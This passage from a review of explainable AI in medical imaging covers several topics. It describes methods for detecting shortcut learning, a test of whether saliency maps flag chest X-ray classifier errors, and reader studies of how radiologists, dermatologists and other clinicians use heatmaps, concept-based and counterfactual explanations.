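| Chest radiographs, pleural effusion | ResNet-50 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.91–0.92 | – |
| Chest radiographs, pleural effusion | InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.79 | 0.79–0.80 | – |
| Brain MRI, Alzheimer's disease | 3D ResNet-50 | – | – | 0.89 |

The partial correlation hardly depended on how the researchers divided the image. It fell as they added films that broke the link with sex, as a measure of reliance should. A common alternative, checking whether a network's internal values predict the attribute, did much worse. For ResNet-50 on chest radiographs, those values predicted sex with an AUC of 0.924 in the biased model and 0.909 in the balanced one, so a network can evidently contain information about sex without basing its diagnosis on it.

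OSCAR also maps the regions that contribute most to the correlation. On faces, the maps marked the lower face, and reducing the influence of those regions raised ResNet-50's accuracy in its worst group from 21% to 75%. On chest radiographs, the marked regions were scattered across the image, and the same correction raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy only from 26% to 30% and slightly lowered InceptionV3's. The scatter may reflect the shadow of breast tissue, but the researchers caution that the networks may not follow such human explanations.

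OSCAR tests only attributes that someone has named and labelled, so it would not discover an unlisted text marker. It also requires training two more networks and inherits any fault in the heatmaps, and its single ranking per dataset hides shortcuts that affect only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last problem by calculating the maps for each image and grouping similar ones. The groups had different error rates, so an auditor could begin with the group that had the highest.

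An established tool called SpRAy clusters heatmaps without needing a named attribute. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and when very few images lacked the shortcut. Images without the shortcut are needed to expose the model's reliance on it.

### Can a heatmap flag a wrong prediction?

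In November 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested whether heatmaps help a hospital decide when to doubt a classifier's result. The researchers trained DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16 on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then evaluated 303,768 decisions per network on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

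To score each heatmap, they used the thoracic region described earlier, a widened outline around the lung and heart masks. The map's enrichment compares the share of its scores inside this region with the region's share of the film:

*E* = (share of scores in the region) / (share of the film in the region)

If the region covers 60% of the hypothetical film and holds 90% of the scores, *E* is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the film has an *E* of 1. Dividing by area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

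Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were wrong. The table gives the AUC for telling correct positive findings from wrong ones. Confidence is the distance between the logit and the network's decision threshold.

| Hospital | DenseNet-121, enrichment | DenseNet-121, confidence | ViT-B/16, enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 |
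| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 |

Even in Hanoi, the one setting where enrichment was clearly informative, the model's confidence was better at filtering out wrong findings. Keeping the more confident half of DenseNet-121's positive findings lowered the share that were wrong from 56.6% to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the highest enrichment.

The researchers also fitted a warning system to NIH data, with and without enrichment. For DenseNet-121, adding enrichment changed the AUC by +0.002 at the NIH, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. At the NIH, more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the system learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, as noted earlier, the relationship was reversed, probably in large part because of the mix of findings. Within most single findings, enrichment was close to chance at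 identifying errors at both the NIH and Hanoi. Refitting the system on Hanoi's labels did not clearly improve it for positive findings either.

LIME and SHAP produced much the same result on a smaller set of films. Enrichment did help with missed findings, but only after the researchers refitted the system with local labels. At Stanford this raised the AUC by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. The hospital would have to label films first, and the researchers suggest using those labels to reset the thresholds instead.

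Thresholds caused much of the trouble. With the NIH threshold, DenseNet-121 detected 41% of enlarged hearts at the NIH and 14% at Stanford, although it still ranked films with enlarged hearts well above the others. If the network missed an enlarged heart, the heatmap would look normal, because the network found the evidence but the threshold was too high.

This is strong evidence against using a heatmap's overall position as an error warning. The researchers did not look for shortcuts, so the study doesn't show that heatmaps are useless for finding them. The thoracic region is also scored as a single unit, so a film on which the network mistook a lung tumour for part of the heart would score as well as one on which it measured the heart correctly. The study did not include transformer-specific attribution methods or human readers.

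### Heatmaps and region scores compared

The two kinds of explanation should fail on different shortcuts. This is what each could be expected to show if the classifier in the invented case had learned one of four:

| Shortcut | Heatmap | Heart and lung scores | The same scores plus "everything else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text marker in the corner | Marks the text | Miss it | High score for "everything else" |
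| Pacemaker over the heart | Marks the device | Credit the heart | Credit the heart |
| Scanner noise across the film | No clear location | Spread over both organs | Spread over all units |
| Patient's sex | Scattered, looks harmless | Spread over both organs | Spread over all units |

The evidence for the heatmap column is better. Heatmaps led DeGrave and colleagues to the side markers and Sourget et al. to the pacemakers, and the marker finding held up when DeGrave's team edited the films. Region scores have not led to a comparable discovery. Brioso and colleagues suggest that scores for false positives could help to debug a segmentation network, but those false positives are not errors measured against a radiologist's outline.

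No study appears to have planted known shortcuts in a medical classifier and counted how often analysts find each one with heatmaps, with organ scores, and with organ scores plus the extra unit for "everything else". Studies also haven't tested whether a high score for that unit predicts errors better than confidence does. Enrichment comes close, but it adds up attribution scores without removing anything. OSCAR's atlas and grids have never been compared on the same images, so we don't know whether named regions reveal a shortcut that squares would miss. None of these comparisons includes rule tests, which could expose a network that uses the size of the optic disc.

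## Do clinicians understand and use these explanations better?

An explanation can expose a shortcut only if the person who sees it understands it and acts on it. Studies of how clinicians respond to explanations often mix together whether they like an explanation, understand it, trust the model and make better decisions, but an explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. For example, a radiologist may like a heatmap but misread it, or may trust the model more on the films where it is wrong.

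Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. The last column counts only studies that measured the outcome explicitly:

| Outcome | Usual measure | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Clinicians rank several explanations | 14 of 18 |
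| Understanding | Clinicians rate clarity or take a comprehension test | 25 of 33 |
| Trust | Clinicians rate their trust in the model | 24 of 33 |
| Deciding better | Researchers compare diagnostic accuracy | 23 of 34 |

The figure for decisions overstates the benefit of explanations, because some studies compared clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. In one study in the review that measured what each added, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 82.5% of brain MRI cases correctly on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

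Clinicians' ratings of their own understanding are also unreliable. In a test of 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output, the doctors often understood less than they thought. More trust helps only when the model is right, and just six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of the six found that they did.

### What radiologists ask for

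*CheXplain* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 39 referring physicians (the doctors who send patients for imaging) and 38 radiologists at a time when few hospitals used AI to read radiographs. A third of the referring physicians expressed trust in a hypothetical AI radiologist, while 38 of the 39 would probably trust a human one. Xie and colleagues concluded that referring physicians often want information from outside the image that supports the result (a justification) more than an explanation of how the AI reached it.

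Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, put similar questions to 26 radiologists and 20 residents, who are still in training. About 14 of the radiologists were senior, with more than ten years' experience. These shares of each group chose an item as something that makes a model explainable:

| Item | Residents | Senior radiologists |
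|---|---|---|
| Predictions based on relevant features | 70% | 86% |
| Heatmaps | 65% | 79% |
| Standard terms and scoring systems | 0% | 86% |

Of the options on the list, standard scoring systems, such as BI-RADS for mammograms, are the closest to a rule-based explanation. Of the 14 senior radiologists, 12 wanted them, and no other option was more popular with that group. None of the 20 residents wanted them, a gap so wide that the residents may not have recognised the option.

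The answers also conflict. Forty-two of the 46 participants said they needed explainability to trust a model, yet most would consider using an unexplained model that performed as well as a radiologist. Among the senior radiologists, 86% worried about bias in the training data, but only half thought an explainable model would be better at revealing it.

In the dementia study described earlier, four radiologists favoured text over heatmaps and wanted explanations to follow diagnostic guidelines. Two neurologists wanted no more than three to five key facts at a time, according to Singh and colleagues, and both groups wanted systems to take a patient's other illnesses into account. All of this concerns what clinicians like or expect to like, and nobody measured whether the preferred text led to better diagnoses.

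### How familiar terms can mislead

A referring physician who wants a justification may read an explanation as one. Suppose the screen shows "enlarged heart, 0.86" for the invented film, with a line of text underneath:

| Text under the 0.86 | What it describes | What a hurried reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Main factor: heart" | The network's output fell most when software hid the heart | The heart is abnormal |
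| "Cardiothoracic ratio 0.51, above 0.50" | The patient, as measured by separate software | The network used the ratio |
| "Finding: enlarged heart" | The output of a network trained to recognise this concept | Someone has established the finding |

The first line could also appear under a healthy film. A normal heart is evidence against the label, so if it lowers the logit by 1.5 and every other region changes it by less, the heart is still the main factor.

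The third line can make a clinician count the same evidence twice. A physician who measures a borderline ratio of 0.51 and then reads "the heart is enlarged" may take the sentence as independent support for the 0.86. If a network produced both from the same film, the sentence adds no independent evidence. Wording can reduce the confusion, for example "the network's output depends most on the heart region; separate software measured a ratio of 0.51".

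Readers of a heatmap have to infer the model's reason themselves. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, point out that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted part of a mole will assume that the model used it. An explanation in clinical terms states the reason, so the reader has even less cause to doubt it.

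None of the studies described here asked clinicians whether such a sentence was about the patient or the model, so they don't show how common the confusion is.

### Three explanations of a risk score

The most direct recent comparison of attribution with rules used patient records, not images. Brown and colleagues trained a network on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient on a general ward would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They then showed 39 nurses and physicians five patients whom the network had flagged as high risk, each with three explanations in random order:

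- **Attribution:** a score for each measurement, such as the heart rate at a given hour, from integrated gradients.
- **Counterfactual:** a version of the record with a few measurements replaced, so that the risk falls below the cut-off for the top 5%.
- **Rule:** an anchor, the set of if-then conditions described in the first section.

Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation on a scale from −2 (disagree strongly) to +2 (agree strongly). They also ranked the five measurements that mattered most for the patient and could change the ranking after each explanation.

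| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrased.) Attribution did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant but small. After adjustment for the order of the explanations, the patient and the participant's background, attribution led by 0.17 to 0.23 points on the three ratings, on a scale that spans four points. When participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end of the survey, attribution's lead on these three ratings was no longer significant.

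Brown and colleagues recommend attribution as the main kind of explanation, but this is weak support for heatmaps. Their attribution scores were assigned to named clinical measurements, which are predefined features like the heart and lungs, so participants never had to work out what a coloured patch meant. The rules were anchors with thresholds that an algorithm had chosen, so the result is also weak evidence about rules that clinicians already know, such as a cardiothoracic ratio above 0.50.

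The display may also have favoured attribution, because the attribution explanation showed every measurement that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, as well as the five with the largest scores.

The study's main limitation is that it did not measure whether participants made better decisions. An expert had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so participants never saw a false alarm. Changes in ranking were not necessarily improvements, and participants rated their own understanding.

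The answers about format were clearer. Thirty of the 39 preferred a short list of the top measurements to a complete one, and 32 of 38 preferred a short rule. Eighteen wanted several types of explanation together, and rules were the least popular part of those combinations. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' opinions did not change.

### Dermatologists and the language of dermoscopy

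Dermatology has the largest studies of explanations in clinical terms. For a 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues had 14 dermatologists annotate 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi with characteristics from a fixed list, such as "grey patterns". They then trained a network to recognise these characteristics. The system was a concept bottleneck model that called a lesion a melanoma if it found at least two melanoma characteristics. Its explanation listed the characteristics and outlined each one's location.

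Then 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions in three phases:

| Phase | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 66.2% |
| AI's diagnosis | 72.3% |
| AI's diagnosis with explanation | 73.2% |

Seeing the AI's diagnosis improved clinicians' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on nevi. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

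Confidence rose by 12% and trust by 18%, according to the paper. These figures seem to be averages of the percentage change in each answer, which a few low starting scores can inflate. On a ten-point scale, average confidence rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8, and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0.

Clinicians agreed with the system slightly more often once they saw explanations (79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%). When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, which is undesirable, though the increase could be due to chance.

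The trust scores also show a preference for plausible explanations. When clinicians and the system both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the system somewhat more if the characteristics it gave matched the ones they had chosen (a correlation of 0.23). For nevi, the correlation was slightly negative. The system's most common explanation for nevi was "melanoma simulator", dermatologists' term for a nevus that looks like a melanoma, because one annotator had applied that label to most of them. Many participants disagreed with this explanation.

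A year later, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) did find a gain in accuracy. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions with the AI's diagnosis alone and then the same 16 with an explanation. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain but equivalent to less than half a lesion per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

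The explained version always came second, so part of the gain may come from participants seeing each lesion twice. Showing the plain diagnosis twice to another group would have measured that effect. The researchers offer other reasons why this study succeeded where the first had not. The classifier was more accurate, participants had fewer tasks, and the system displayed only the characteristic with the highest confidence instead of all of them.

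To train on images without annotations, the researchers had also given the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics. The two outputs shared the same internal features, but the diagnosis no longer followed from the listed characteristics. The explanation that improved accuracy was therefore less firmly tied to the prediction than the earlier one, which had not improved it. Clinicians may benefit from a relevant reminder of what to look for, even if the model did not rely on it.

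Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists' eyes settled on more points per lesion when they had explanations. When they agreed with the AI, the average was 16.7 with explanations and 14.2 without. When they disagreed, the averages were 22.7 and 19.6. Neither study included a group that saw only a heatmap, so they cannot show whether dermoscopic terms work better than a heatmap.

### When the model is wrong

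The hardest test of an explanation is a wrong prediction, because the clinician then needs a reason not to rely on the model. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with six radiologists and 36 lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be cancer. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the nodules. For a third of the nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's malignancy score. For another third, they also saw scores for clinical attributes, such as roundness and edge sharpness. For the rest, they saw the attribute scores and prototypes, which are example images of each attribute.

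The radiologists' accuracy was highest with the full explanation when the model was right, and lowest with it when the model was wrong. When the model was wrong, they were about as accurate with attribute scores alone as with no explanation. Their confidence in wrong predictions tended to rise as they were shown more of the explanation. Even so, five of the six said the attribute scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes.

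The three versions used different nodules, so some of the differences in results may reflect harder cases. The radiologists also saw only one flat image per nodule instead of the full scan, which may have made them more likely to defer to the model. Still, explanations that used the same criteria radiologists are trained to apply did not protect them from being misled.

Counterfactual images did slightly better against heatmaps in *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023). Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, judged 240 positive predictions from a DenseNet-121, half of them false. They saw each X-ray once with three attribution maps and once with a short video in which a generative model gradually removed the features the classifier had relied on. They rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5.

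| Predictions | Change in confidence, video compared with maps |
|---|---|
| Correct | +0.15 (significant) |
| False | +0.04 (not significant) |

A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false ones. Overall, the video raised confidence in correct predictions slightly but did not lower it in false ones. It did best on masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. On some of these films, the video shrank a port (a device implanted under the skin for giving drugs), which made it clear that the classifier had mistaken the port for a mass.

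Both radiologists found the videos more intuitive than the maps, but participants in Ketabi and colleagues' survey chose counterfactuals less often than any other kind of explanation. People may not know which explanations they will find useful until they have tried them.

A much larger study, published by Jabbour and colleagues in JAMA in 2023, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model. In it, 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. They saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

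*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 points above baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell 11.3 points below it when they saw biased predictions alone. When explanations accompanied the biased predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine points, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, and the improvement was too small to count as protection.

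The explanations had revealed the fault, but the clinicians did not act on it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of patients over 80, for whom the explanations highlighted low bone density, which has no bearing on the diagnosis. A sentence such as "hiding the bones lowers the logit most" would make the problem more explicit than a coloured patch, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test one.

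The clinicians took part between April 2022 and January 2023. Brown and colleagues note that by late 2024, about 66% of physicians in an American Medical Association survey used some form of machine learning in practice. Doctors with more experience of AI errors might be more suspicious or more complacent than these participants were.

Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical clinical attributes reduced their reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so a faulty attribution method cannot account for the result, but the experiment did not test explanations from a real model.

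In another study in the review, 28 clinicians assessed possible breast cancers with increasingly elaborate explanations, from a confidence score to a detailed outline of the tumour. As the detail increased, their accuracy fell and they found the explanations harder to understand.

### Is there a winner so far?

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that concept-based and example-based explanations support decisions better than heatmaps and are less likely to encourage overreliance. Their best evidence comes from two studies of prostate MRI. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly for understanding, trust and usefulness. In the other, seven radiologists responded well to interactive concept-based explanations and scored the scans more accurately. The studies used different radiologists and different systems, so differences between the systems may explain the contrast.

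The evidence on overreliance is weaker than the review suggests. Two of the studies it cites against attribution methods tested other kinds of explanation. The lung nodule study used attribute scores and prototypes, with no heatmaps. The other study compared SHAP with explanations built from decision trees, which are a form of rule. Its ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time whatever the format, although the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases. They preferred SHAP in 58% of cases.

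In the largest example-based study, counterfactual images scored higher than LIME and another attribution method on trust and satisfaction, but the 118 participants were not experts. The strongest results for reducing overreliance came from two small studies, with 10 and 16 readers. One presented evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. Both made clinicians compare alternatives, which may matter more than the terms an explanation uses.

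In a trial in obstetric ultrasound practice, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in about three quarters of cases. The trial measured perceived usefulness, and the review that reports it mentions no heatmap for comparison. In an emergency department trial, heatmaps did not change the diagnoses of 45 physicians reading chest radiographs for COVID-19.

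### Small samples and missing comparisons

The median study in the review had 10 clinicians, and about 60% of the studies had a high risk of bias. The gain in the second dermatology study shows how far this falls short. Its effect size was 0.29, meaning that the average improvement was 0.29 of the standard deviation of the individual changes. The number of readers needed for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, when each reader works both with and without the explanation, is roughly

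*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.29² = 93

With ten readers, the effect would have to be about three times as large for a study to detect it. Most reader studies could therefore miss a real benefit or harm from explanations.

None of the reader studies described above made the most important comparison, which would show clinicians the same classifier's predictions with a heatmap, scores for anatomical units or a clinical measurement, and then compare their diagnoses. Brown and colleagues' study compared attribution with rules directly, but it used patient records and included no wrong predictions. The dermatology studies compared explanations in clinical terms with no explanation, and the video study compared heatmaps with another kind of image.

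For the invented film, such a trial would show one group of radiologists the heatmap, a second the statement "hiding the heart lowers the logit most", a third the ratio of 0.51, and a fourth only the 0.86. It would include films the network gets wrong and report accuracy on those separately. It should also ask the radiologists what each explanation means.

Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time, so nobody knows whether they learn when to distrust an explanation or stop reading it. Studies of how explanations affect patients are also missing.
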